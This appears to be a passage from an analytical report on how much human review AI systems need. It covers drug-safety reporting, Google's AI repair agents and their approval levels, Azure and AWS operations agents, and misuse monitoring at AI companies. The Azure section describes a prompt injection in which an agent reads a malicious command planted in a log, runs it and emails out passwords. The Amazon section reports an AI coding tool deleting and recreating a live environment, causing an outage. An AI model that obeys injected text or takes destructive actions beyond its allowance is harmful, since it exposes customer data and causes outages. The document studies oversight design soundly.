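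Medical reviewers examining a series of cases can still open a group of suspected duplicates and confirm or change the reference case. The regulator concluded that this check removes the risk for such reviews. It has not finished assessing the risk for signal calculations, where nobody makes this check, and has not studied how removing the duplicates affects the discovery of signals.

According to CIOMS, the regulator planned periodic audits but did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan. The use cases predate the guidance, so the system was not built to comply with it. Still, under the CIOMS rule, the regulator has only partly justified leaving people out. It has good evidence that the software finds duplicates, but the rule also calls for assessing the effects of the software's errors and taking measures to limit the damage.

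### Reducing review in stages

A company can reduce human review gradually as good results accumulate, as CIOMS describes, rather than choosing once between full review and none. It should set the criteria for each reduction in advance. If performance falls, it should restore some or all of the review until results are acceptable again.

In use case C, a contractor introduced an AI translation assistant in 2021 for reports written in Portuguese and later added five more languages. Human translators checked every translation, and the pilot still reduced the effort by about 30%. By the time of the CIOMS report, fewer than 10% of translations needed correction, and the team was considering having translators check only samples, with sample sizes that depended on the language.

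Smaller samples save work but delay the discovery of a fault. A hypothetical company uses a classifier to sort 1,000 reports a week, of which 200 are serious. The classifier correctly identifies 196 of these but also marks 34 non-serious reports as serious. The other 770 reports, including four serious ones, go into the non-serious pile. At launch, staff check everything. After six months of good results, they check one in ten reports in the non-serious pile, or 77 a week, and find a missed serious case about every two or three weeks.

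Then a new reporting app starts to use "inpatient stay" where older forms had "hospitalised". The classifier doesn't recognise the phrase and now misses 20 serious reports a week. The weekly sample contains about two of them, which staff might at first attribute to chance. After four weeks they have found about eight, when they would normally expect one or two, and the fault is clear. By then another 72 serious reports are unread in the non-serious pile.

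At this point the company should follow CIOMS's advice and resume reviewing all non-serious reports until staff have corrected the problem. Reviewing 786 reports a week at six minutes each takes 79 hours, or the time of two full-time employees. The company would also need to review about 2,800 reports from the previous four weeks that nobody had checked.

A company that cuts staff as its review samples shrink may not have enough people to return to full review. RAPS notes that CIOMS expects drug safety to depend less on large teams as AI takes over some of their tasks. CIOMS also warns that the remaining workforce may be smaller and less experienced. It recommends including AI in the business continuity plan. This company's plan would have to identify who could read 786 extra reports a week at short notice.

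The form of incoming reports can also change, making old test results less useful even when the model stays the same. CIOMS therefore recommends continuing to monitor a fixed model even if it did better than people in testing. When developers change a system, reviewers should concentrate on samples that the change affects. A second, independent model could also help people monitor the first. In the example, a simple program that searched for words related to hospital treatment might have exposed the fault in the first week.

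### Dismissing false signals

At the end of the process, software can help decide which signals an expert should review. The study behind use case F tested this on FAERS reports about galcanezumab, a drug that prevents migraine. Its method searches for other medicines that could explain the reported event.

The software first selects drugs to compare with galcanezumab that are chemically similar or prescribed for the same condition. It then calculates which events people report disproportionately often and uses a conditional inference tree, a statistical method that repeatedly divides data into groups, to find other medicines that appear unusually often in the same reports. If the label of one of these medicines lists the event as a side effect, the researchers remove the reports that mention that medicine and repeat the calculation, and the signal counts as false if it disappears.

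The method dismissed 20% of signals when the comparison drug was erenumab, 14.29% when it was topiramate and 13.33% when it was amitriptyline. For the remaining signals, the researchers estimated that people would have to examine 15.32% to 26.41% fewer galcanezumab cases. They did not measure hours saved.

More importantly, CIOMS gives no rate of wrongly dismissed signals. The 86% success rate it reports covers only the selection of comparison drugs. Another medicine the patient was taking may have caused the harm, but its presence does not rule out the new drug. Suppose the woman in Lisbon was also taking an antibiotic whose label mentions liver damage. Removing her report would be a mistake if the migraine drug had caused the damage, or if only the combination was harmful.

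In the study, medical experts validated the output, and people still had to check the labels of the other medicines. CIOMS says the method needs further validation on different drugs and databases. If a company used the method to close signals without human review, the task would belong in the high-risk corner of the FDA matrix, and the published results would not be enough to justify that use.

### Whether people would catch a rare signal

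The best argument for keeping a person at this stage is that a reviewer can use knowledge the database lacks. A doctor may know that the woman's symptoms began too soon for the antibiotic to have caused them, or may call the pharmacist to ask about alcohol. CIOMS says systems that deal with complex relationships between drugs and side effects often need a human in the loop for such reasons. It considers simpler tasks, such as removing names or coding terms, more suitable for automation with little human involvement. It has also warned that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could damage the system's ability to assess causes in individual cases.

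However, the argument for review is weakened by the low prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. CIOMS warns of this effect when people check high-performing systems. Suppose software dismisses 2,000 signals a year and two of them are real. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each dismissal will work 1,000 hours a year. If she recognises 70% of real signals, she will find 1.4 a year on average, but if long runs of correct dismissals reduce her recognition rate to 30%, she will find 0.6.

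Even the lower figure might justify the cost when the effect is liver failure from a widely used drug, but the company could use the same hours better. If 200 of the dismissed signals involve death, organ failure or another grave outcome, the reviewer could spend five hours on each, with time to read the original reports instead of the software's summary, and leave the other signals to the software. If both real signals were in this group, they would make up one in 100 of the items she saw instead of one in 1,000. The company would accept a greater chance of missing a milder side effect, and a risk assessment should record that choice.

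Companies have little evidence on how well such a reviewer would perform. CIOMS acknowledges that drug safety has only limited experience of testing people and AI as a team. Old signals make poor test material because experts already know which drugs turned out to be harmful. CIOMS suggests putting simulated errors into training exercises to combat automation bias, and a company could use the same exercises to test its reviewers. But reviewers who know that an exercise contains errors may check more carefully than they normally would.

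## Google's rules for AI agents that repair its live services

Google has built AI agents that can diagnose and repair faults in its online services, with rules about when they need a person's approval. It built them because users are affected for longer when a repair waits for human review. An expert can take half an hour to review a drug safety signal, but the same delay when an online service fails gives its users another half hour of failure, which Google Cloud measures in "Bad Customer Minutes".

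Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out Google's rules for these agents in their paper on site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping live services running. The paper is undated, but Devineni, in *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*, says it was published on 28 May 2026. The rules are company policy, so Google can change them when it likes. They restrict what an agent may change in a live service, and on whose authority, but they do not exclude any kind of model. The agents run on Gemini, a large language model of the sort that the draft Annex 22 would keep out of critical drug manufacturing.

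### Five levels of autonomy

The paper divides the work between people and software as follows:

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approving the repair | Carrying it out | Handling several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1: Assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2: Partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
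| L3: High | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4: Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The paper's table labels the approval column "Mitigate", but the text calls this step approval. The last column covers incidents that need several steps, and a change of plan if one fails.

In the table, software does the monitoring at every level, even L0. The text describes L0 as fully human-driven, with automated monitoring starting only at L1. The table is probably closer to practice, because even the text's L0 engineers start from an alert. The levels differ mainly in who approves a repair and who carries it out. At L2, a person approves the plan and the software then makes the change. At L3, the software approves its own plan, but only for actions within set limits, and engineers often receive a notification.

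Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as a short stage in which engineers learn to trust the safety checks, or as a fallback when one of those checks fails. To move up to L3, an agent must show sustained success on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right repair. Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version, so "undo the latest release" would fail because it names neither.

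The paper gives no pass mark. As a rough guide, an agent that handled 300 randomly chosen incidents without a mistake would probably have an error rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 incidents without a mistake, far more than a fault that happens twice a year can supply.

The verified answers may also contain errors. When an incident ends, software suggests what the repair was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong. An agent that later made the same mistake would pass the test.

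### Detectr and AI Alert

Two of Google's systems only monitor and report problems. Detectr uses users' complaints to find outages in four passes: it removes irrelevant posts, groups related complaints, discards groups that look like noise, and writes a report for the team concerned. Suppose 300 people complain within ten minutes that their uploaded videos have no sound. The servers' measurements may look normal because every upload finished without an error, but the complaints would still form a group.

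Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat the number of complaints as a sign of severity, and expect little noise because complaining takes effort. If a fault affects few people, or people who seldom complain, Detectr could still discard the group of complaints about it as too small. The paper mentions nobody who checks the discarded groups, so this part of the monitoring may well be unsupervised, even though Detectr changes nothing in the live service. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use Detectr. Google credits it with sparing customers hundreds of hours of disruption, but publishes no count of its misses or false alarms.

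AI Alert adds context to an alert before it reaches the on-call engineer. It typically has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and records of which services depend on one another. For the silent videos, it might add that the audio software was changed shortly before the first complaint, with a link to the record of that change. AI Alert has read-only access, so it cannot undo the change.

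A two-minute search is long for an outage, but it adds little delay if it runs while the engineer is getting to a computer. Google's core infrastructure teams aim to acknowledge an alert within five minutes, according to @IT's *猶予は5分 Googleは生成AIで障害対応をどう効率化しているか* (2026).

A broad search can also turn up evidence that an engineer would not have looked for. Palcuie, who works on reliability at Anthropic and previously worked at Google, gives an example in his 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. On New Year's Eve he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate a burst of server errors. Claude traced the errors to about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, found that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported the errors as an ordinary bug.

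### One incident from alert to repair

AI Operator can change the live service. Suppose a photo service's traffic is split equally among five groups of machines, called cells, each running at 60% of its capacity. At 02:10, an alert shows that one in ten requests to the third cell is failing.

AI Operator starts several investigations at once. It examines the logs, the state of the machines and the jobs that depend on them, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. The on-call engineer can follow its recorded reasoning on a screen, comment on any step or redirect it. By 02:14 it has attributed the incident to a faulty network switch and proposes draining the cell, which means sending its traffic to the other four.

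AI Operator cannot drain the cell directly and must send the request to Actus, a separate control system that the paper also calls the Actuation Agent. Actus checks that the request concerns an open incident and does not conflict with another action, then tests the plan in a dry run. The four remaining cells would rise to 75% of capacity, so they have room for the traffic.

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, and an engineer has to accept the repair before it goes ahead. For minor incidents it works at L3, and the drain can begin at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define either category or explain who sorts incidents into them, although the sorting determines whether anybody approves the repair.

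AI Operator then waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. If the errors continue, it investigates again and tries a different repair. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its permitted limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a full record of what it has tried. Google has run it on thousands of incidents but gives no success rate. The paper shows one correct diagnosis and one wrong one. After the wrong one, another language model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

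### Dry runs, downgrades and the emergency stop

Google requires every tool built for agents to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. If the same switch failed during the evening peak, with each cell at 85% of capacity, draining one cell would push the other four to 106%. The dry run would reveal the overload before any traffic moved.

In a case between these two, a drain would work but leave little spare capacity. With the cells at 75%, draining one would raise the remaining four to 94%. Actus might give this plan a high risk score. When it detects a high score or an unusual state in live systems, it automatically downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Human review therefore depends on current conditions as well as the type of repair.

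Google accepts a model whose answers vary, which the draft Annex 22 does not allow. Google puts deterministic checks between the model and the live service, much like the guardrails that EMA asked its experts about.

These checks can show that a repair is safe to attempt even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the errors came from a shared database, draining the cell could pass every check and fix nothing. A dry run may also rest on a false assumption. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a storage cluster whose machines did not use their first disk. A year after the cluster was set up, an automatic program treated the unused disk as evidence that the machines held no data, and erased all of them. The data survived in copies elsewhere. A dry run built on the same assumption would have predicted a harmless cleanup of empty machines.

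If agents start to make an outage worse, engineers can use what Google calls the "Red Button" to pause every agent action under way, block new actions or withdraw L3 permission from all agents. Agents also have rate limits and their own identities, with only the permissions they need.

An emergency stop puts a person on the loop, but it works only if somebody notices the damage in time. Withdrawing L3 permission also creates work for engineers. If agents normally made 30 minor repairs an hour without approval, withdrawing that permission during a major outage would leave engineers with 30 requests an hour to answer.

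### What the time savings measure

Google judges many of these tools by mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop an incident's effects. In a Google A/B test, which compares work with and without a tool, this time fell by 10% when software gave on-call engineers a likely cause and ways to verify it. This is reasonable evidence that the suggestions helped.

The larger figure comes from Investigation Dashboards, which collect the evidence for an incident on one screen. They draw on more than a hundred automatic troubleshooting programs written by product teams. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 44% for supported incidents, which would shorten the 60 minutes to about 34, but they do not describe the comparison they used. If Google compared supported incidents with all others, part of the gap could exist because teams wrote programs for familiar faults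 first. The researchers also credit anomaly detection with 195% more findings, nearly three times as many, but do not report how many were useful.

Google reports all these figures about itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and it sells AI. The tools are built partly on Gemini and other commercial Google products, according to the companion post to the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Outside readers also learn little from Google's published demonstration of Gemini CLI, a tool in which engineers type requests to the model and approve each proposed action. The tool finds a bug within two minutes, but Carlesso (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, describes the incident as simulated.

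The 10% and 44% figures both concern help with the investigation, while a person still decides on the repair, so they don't measure what happens when Google removes human approval. If an incident lasts 34 minutes and the engineer spends three of them considering the proposed repair, removing the approval can save at most three minutes. Google could measure the effect by randomly assigning similar minor incidents to L2 or L3, then comparing the time taken and the number of harmful repairs.

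Older, simpler software provides better evidence. According to Google, engineers on its advertising systems once needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch a failed database to its standby. In 2009 they finished a program called Decider, which did this in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. An engineer who had to be woken could not have approved the switch that quickly. But Decider followed one known procedure, whereas AI Operator first has to work out what is wrong.

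### The argument that review cannot keep up

Google's argument for less manual review is based on the number of code changes. Organisations hope AI will let their programmers produce up to four times as many, though this is a target, not a measured result. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a day at 15 minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. Reviewing 400 changes would take 100 hours, and if the team did not grow, each change would get less than four minutes.

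Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review under these conditions to lead to fatigue and "rubber-stamping", in which reviewers approve changes without properly checking them. They would have engineers review designs and policies before AI writes the code. They would also keep the agents that write and test the code strictly separate, so that the two do not make the same mistakes.

The warning about rubber-stamping concerns code review, and the paper offers no evidence that on-call engineers also rubber-stamp repairs. For incidents, it argues that Google needs agents that can repair routine faults if the company wants to release four times as many changes without spending more on operations.

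This argument is weaker for serious incidents, because they are much rarer than code changes. If a team went from two serious incidents a week to eight, and each approval took three minutes, its engineers would spend 24 minutes a week on approvals. They would have time for that, and the main drawback would be the delay for users.

The case for letting automation act without human approval is stronger for small repairs. Every day, thousands of Google's machines fail and are sent for repair without its reliability engineers having to do anything. When the right action is easy to define, Google sees no point in having a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run". The book also says automation should stay within well-defined areas, because it can make a bad situation worse.

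More code also makes it harder for an engineer to judge whether to approve a repair. If dozens of changes follow a faulty one, restoring the old version may also remove security fixes, and the engineer has to know about them before she agrees. Google therefore wants more switches that turn off a single feature, which an engineer can understand quickly. It also wants AI to write patches during an outage, but someone would have to review that additional machine-written code while the service is down.

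### Engineers who no longer handle incidents

An engineer can catch a wrong diagnosis, or take over from an agent, only if she knows the system well. Google acknowledged in a 2016 book that as automation covers more of the daily work, operators lose practice and their understanding of the system goes out of date, so they cannot run it when the automation fails. The book recommends regular drills. Its chapter *Being On-Call* also advises limiting the number of engineers who share on-call duty so that they "do not lose touch with the production systems".

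Suppose twelve engineers share 240 incidents a year, or 20 each. If agents take over 80% of them, 48 remain, or four per engineer. These will mostly be the hard ones, because the agents will have handled the easier ones.

In the newer paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue instead that artificially preserving manual skills is counterproductive when manual work cannot keep up. They want engineers to move to designing the limits within which agents act. Yet their system still sends people the incidents that agents cannot solve and the repairs that Actus rates as risky. Designing good limits is useful preparation for this work, but it is not the same as finding a fault during a live incident.

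Palcuie describes a mistake by Claude that takes experience to catch. The servers that run Claude store intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. When they lose these results, they must repeat a lot of work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, it blamed a rise in demand and recommended more servers. He recognized the fault because he had seen it often, but he expects a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation. Anthropic sells Claude, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness.

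He also doubts that engineers learn much when the software finds a repair, they approve it, and it works. Junior staff lose the easy incidents they used to practise on. If he is right, L2 does not solve the problem, because the engineers who approve repairs will lose the knowledge they need to judge them.

The evidence for this loss of skill comes mostly from other work. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Skill formation declined most among developers who left all the coding to the AI. The study tested what people learned from programming tasks, so it is better evidence about how junior engineers learn than about whether experienced ones forget how to handle an outage.

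*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about beginners, who may never learn enough to take over from an agent. People may also not notice their own decline, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), which draws on research by Joyner and colleagues. A company that wants to know whether its engineers can still take over should therefore test them rather than rely on their confidence.

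Google has a partial answer to this objection. Some systems no longer have a manual procedure, so there is no skill to preserve, and the sensible backup is a second automatic system. The companion post to the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues requires agents to have backup options, automatic or manual, and business continuity plans that cover AI failures. The objection matters most where the backup is a person.

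Even there, this doesn't mean every minor repair should wait for approval, since approving repairs may do little to maintain engineers' skills. To maintain their skills, engineers need to handle some incidents themselves. In the team of twelve, agents took over 192 incidents a year. If the engineers handled one in ten of these without the agent, and each lasted 20 minutes longer as a result, users would suffer about six extra hours of disruption a year. Drills on simulated faults would avoid that disruption.

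## Cloud operations agents: approval settings and an outage at Amazon

Google decides for itself what its agents may repair. Companies that rent computing from Microsoft's Azure or from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, can use an agent built by the provider. Their engineers start from the provider's default settings and choose how much the agent may do without approval. Both providers let their agents monitor and investigate unattended. Microsoft also lets customers allow its agent to repair a live service without approval, while AWS requires an operator to approve every change.

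### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent investigates a fault, works out a repair and can carry it out in one of two run modes. In Review mode, the agent might propose restarting a web application that has run short of memory, then wait for someone to press "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft also mentions a ReadOnly option for agents that only monitor.

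A new agent starts in Review mode, which Microsoft's documentation calls the default. But engineers also set a mode for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and these start as Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. An engineer could therefore see "Review" in the agent's general settings, write a new response plan without changing its mode, and end up with an agent that makes repairs without approval. The default for response plans is looser than Microsoft's own advice, which is to use Review for incidents in live services and for security alerts.

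It also advises customers to begin in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve the proposals. This works for common faults, but a fault that happens twice a year has only about a one-in-seven chance of occurring in four weeks. A run of approvals is also weaker evidence than the verified repairs Google uses, because some engineers approve without looking.

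In Review mode, only an SRE Agent Administrator can approve a change. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example in which the agent drafts a repair and a manager with that role approves it. If the engineer on call at night doesn't have the role, the agent can't make the repair until someone who does approves it.

The customer separately decides what the agent's own Azure identity may read or change. If the agent lacks permission for a repair, it must ask an Administrator to lend theirs, even in Autonomous mode. Microsoft says the agent does not keep the borrowed permission afterwards. If a customer gives the agent only read access, a person must therefore still approve each repair in any mode. With broad permissions, the agent can run any command that a person could run from Azure's command line.

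Review mode is also limited in scope, with approval buttons appearing only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds further checks. This matters because the agent reads text that outsiders can influence. In slides for a conference on reliability engineering, Budichenko describes an attacker who makes an application write a malicious command into its own log. The agent reads the log while investigating, carries out the command and leaks passwords or customer data. In review mode, an engineer could refuse a strange change to the servers, but the agent could still send the data out by email.

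### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS says the roles that customers create for its DevOps Agent should grant only the read permissions an investigation needs. The agent could not change anything until 25 August 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026).

That ability is off by default. To turn it on, the customer must first register an "action role", which limits what the agent can do in the account, and then enable agent actions. The agent then pauses before each change until an operator approves or rejects it. If the operator approves, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation on the resources involved. The customer can turn the whole feature off but has no setting that removes the approval step.

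The ready-made policy for the action role permits nearly everything except changes to identities and credentials. But the agent can carry out only operations on a list that AWS maintains, and it won't make some kinds of change at all. For example, it won't delete resources, even if the role allows it and the operator has approved. AWS wants operators to delete resources themselves, with their own credentials.

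These limits affected what the agent could repair in Takayama's test. Takayama removed a firewall rule in a demonstration system, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule, but it could not carry out the plan because the operation was not on AWS's list. In a second scenario, a network route was missing. The agent asked for permission, Takayama pressed "Approve", and the agent added the route and the application recovered.

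| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data and proposes a repair | Without approval | Without approval |
| Carries out a repair | After approval in Review mode, at once in Autonomous mode | After approval, every time |
| Default | Review for the agent, Autonomous for response plans and scheduled tasks | Cannot make changes |
| What the customer can change | The mode, for each plan or task | Whether the agent can make changes at all |
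| Permissions for a repair | Its own, or an Administrator's on loan | Temporary credentials for the approved operation |

The AWS rules may not last. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS introduced the AWS Ops Agent at its re:Invent 2026 conference as the next evolution of the DevOps Agent. At the same event, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, complained that many companies still approve their agents' actions one by one, which he thinks limits the technology's usefulness. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes his alternative, a service called Greenlight. It derives rules from a company's processes and security policies, then enforces them outside the environment where the agent runs, so the agent cannot get around them. Google's deterministic checks work similarly.

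### The Cost Explorer outage

AWS's own engineers had already had trouble with an agent that could make changes. In December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Kiro is not a monitoring system, but the engineers were apparently using it for the last step of the same work, repairing a fault in a live service.

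The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which rests on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the tool decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case.

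Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed an interruption to Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage or databases, and said that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon's spokesperson called the event brief, but the company gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

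The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that it had affected AWS was entirely false. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company disputed its location but not that it occurred.

Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action, so either the engineer had changed that setting or somebody authorised the step that caused the December outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the setting had been changed. If somebody did authorise the step, human review failed to prevent the outage.

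Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and, according to the newspaper, trained its staff.

### Missing approval or excessive access

If the trouble was that an agent acted without a second person's check, the remedy is an approval rule that specifies who approves. Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer using it, and the DevOps Agent's approval can also come from the person who asked for the repair. Such a prompt gives the engineer a chance to reconsider but doesn't require anyone else to review the action. Azure's rule comes closer to a second person's check when the engineer handling the incident is not an Administrator.

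A second person would still have to notice that "recreate" meant deleting a working system first, and know what depended on that system. Many reviewers might not look that closely. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to the project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software that scans code for faults, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

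Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage. On that account, it would be better to remove the permission than to require approval for AI actions alone, which would leave typed commands unchecked. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in live systems at all, with or without AI. A permission limit also works at three in the morning, when an approver may be too tired to review a request carefully.

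The role would have let anyone using it delete the environment, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement includes no comparison with work done without them.

A company would have good reason to tighten its rules even after a user error, so the new safeguards are weak evidence against Amazon's claim of simple user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. AWS's choice of peer review is more telling because, according to the newspaper, that was the missing check. The remedy therefore fits the newspaper's account at least as well as Amazon's. Amazon says the new rule covers access to production in general, not AI specifically.

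The two explanations are compatible, and AWS's later products address both. The DevOps Agent does not delete resources, and that limit would have prevented the reported deletion even if a tired engineer had approved it. At re:Invent 2026, AWS announced a system that gives each agent its own verifiable identity, so a company does not have to let it use an employee's permissions. AWS has also published a way to combine the DevOps Agent with Kiro's command-line version to deploy repairs based on the agent's findings. These limits may not apply to Kiro, so a customer who combines the two has to check Kiro's permissions separately.

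### When the agent only gives advice

An agent can cause harm even when it isn't allowed to act. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing product prices for six hours. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

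Here a person made the decision and carried it out, which is more human control than any of the approval settings above requires. The engineer could have caught the error only by opening the wiki page and seeing that it was old.

Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

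The team behind Kiro relies on advice of this kind in its own operations. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alert arrived because a model's answers were stopping halfway. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with links to its evidence. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. The engineer on call still had to choose between the two, which was the hard part of the decision, and gave the answer in one sentence.

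In ambiguous cases, the team asks models from three different companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This might catch one model's faulty reasoning, but it would help less with an outdated wiki, because all three could read the same page and agree. When an engineer corrects the agent, the agent also corrects the document that misled it, which is a more promising precaution against outdated pages.

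### How often the diagnosis is right, and what a wrong one costs

AWS says its DevOps Agent is 94% accurate at finding root causes, based on reports from customers and partners who tried it before its general release. The figure pools many users, and customers may never discover some wrong diagnoses, for example when a restart clears the symptoms but leaves the real fault in place.

Public benchmarks avoid that problem because the testers know the cause of each fault in advance. In OpenRCA, a model diagnoses past failures from their logs and measurements, while in ITBench, agents work on faults in a running test system. However, results from 2025 are a poor guide to the agents on sale in late 2026 because the models inside them have changed. OpenRCA also tests only diagnosis, and an agent that finds the right cause can still choose a harmful repair.

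If the 94% figure is correct, an agent that diagnoses 100 incidents a year will get six wrong. If the agent only advises, and each wrong diagnosis delays an engineer by 20 minutes, users suffer two extra hours of disruption a year. This assumes that the engineer notices the error. If she follows the bad advice, the damage is the same as if the agent had acted itself.

If the agent acts, the harm from a mistake depends mostly on how easily someone can undo the repair. In Microsoft's example, restarting an application causes 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, so six mistaken restarts would cause at most six minutes. The agent might also take perhaps ten minutes after each one to detect that the fault remains, which brings the total to 66 minutes. If a person took three minutes to approve each restart, the 100 repairs would be delayed by 300 minutes in total. Approval would therefore do more harm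 than the errors it prevented, even if the approver caught every one.

The result is reversed for deletions, because a single 13-hour outage lasts 780 minutes, about as long as two and a half years of those approvals. But the company doesn't need to approve every restart to prevent such an outage. If five of the 100 repairs are hard to undo, requiring approval for only those five takes 15 minutes a year. The main difficulty is sorting the repairs correctly, since a command that looks like a routine restart may also erase data that the application kept in memory.

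### The claim of faster repairs

AWS advertises speed as the DevOps Agent's main benefit. According to AWS, customers and partners in the same early trials reported up to 75% less time to resolve an incident, which is the best result and not the typical one. Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026) quotes Swami Sivasubramanian, an AWS vice president, as claiming in March 2026 that the agent made resolution three to five times faster. The two figures don't quite agree, since a best result of 75% less time is only four times as fast, but they may measure different things.

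Both are vendor claims with no published comparison to support them. Like Google's figures, they also provide no evidence about removing human approval, because Sivasubramanian made his claim five months before the DevOps Agent could make any changes.

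## How AI companies monitor the use of their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their services for misuse by customers as well as for faults. Misuse alerts concern what people type into a chatbot, so checking one means reading somebody's conversation. A mistake can lead to that person losing their account or being visited by police.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Its software scans what people write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or send the case for a deeper investigation that rates the risk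 against structured criteria.

Suppose a user asks which poisons doctors in the 1920s could not detect. A classifier may flag the question, but a reviewer who reads the previous ten messages will see that the user is writing a detective novel. Context can also make a case look worse, because a series of mild questions may together reveal a plan.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. A person could hardly approve each block while the user waits, and a false alarm deprives the user of only one answer. OpenAI admits that the classifiers also miss content they should block, usually because they underestimate how severe it is.

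Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs its detection systems, and the company may warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take 950,000 hours, or about 900 full-time employees for the six months. Software probably makes most of these decisions, though Anthropic does not state this on the page. Many bans may need little judgment, since Anthropic also bans accounts created in countries it does not serve.

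The companies' published accounts give these answers on who decides:

| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | Software | Probably software, since the user is waiting |
| Warning a user | The 2026 statement does not mention warnings | The transparency page does not specify |
| Banning an account | Staff assess the flag first | Probably software in most cases, judging by the numbers |
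| Telling the police | Staff decide | The transparency page covers requests from police, but not referrals to them |

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Its statement does not specify whether staff review each of these actions, which leaves one gap in the third row. A ban can also affect people who did nothing wrong. Many businesses build products on these models through a programming interface, so banning one business could shut down a help desk that thousands of people use.

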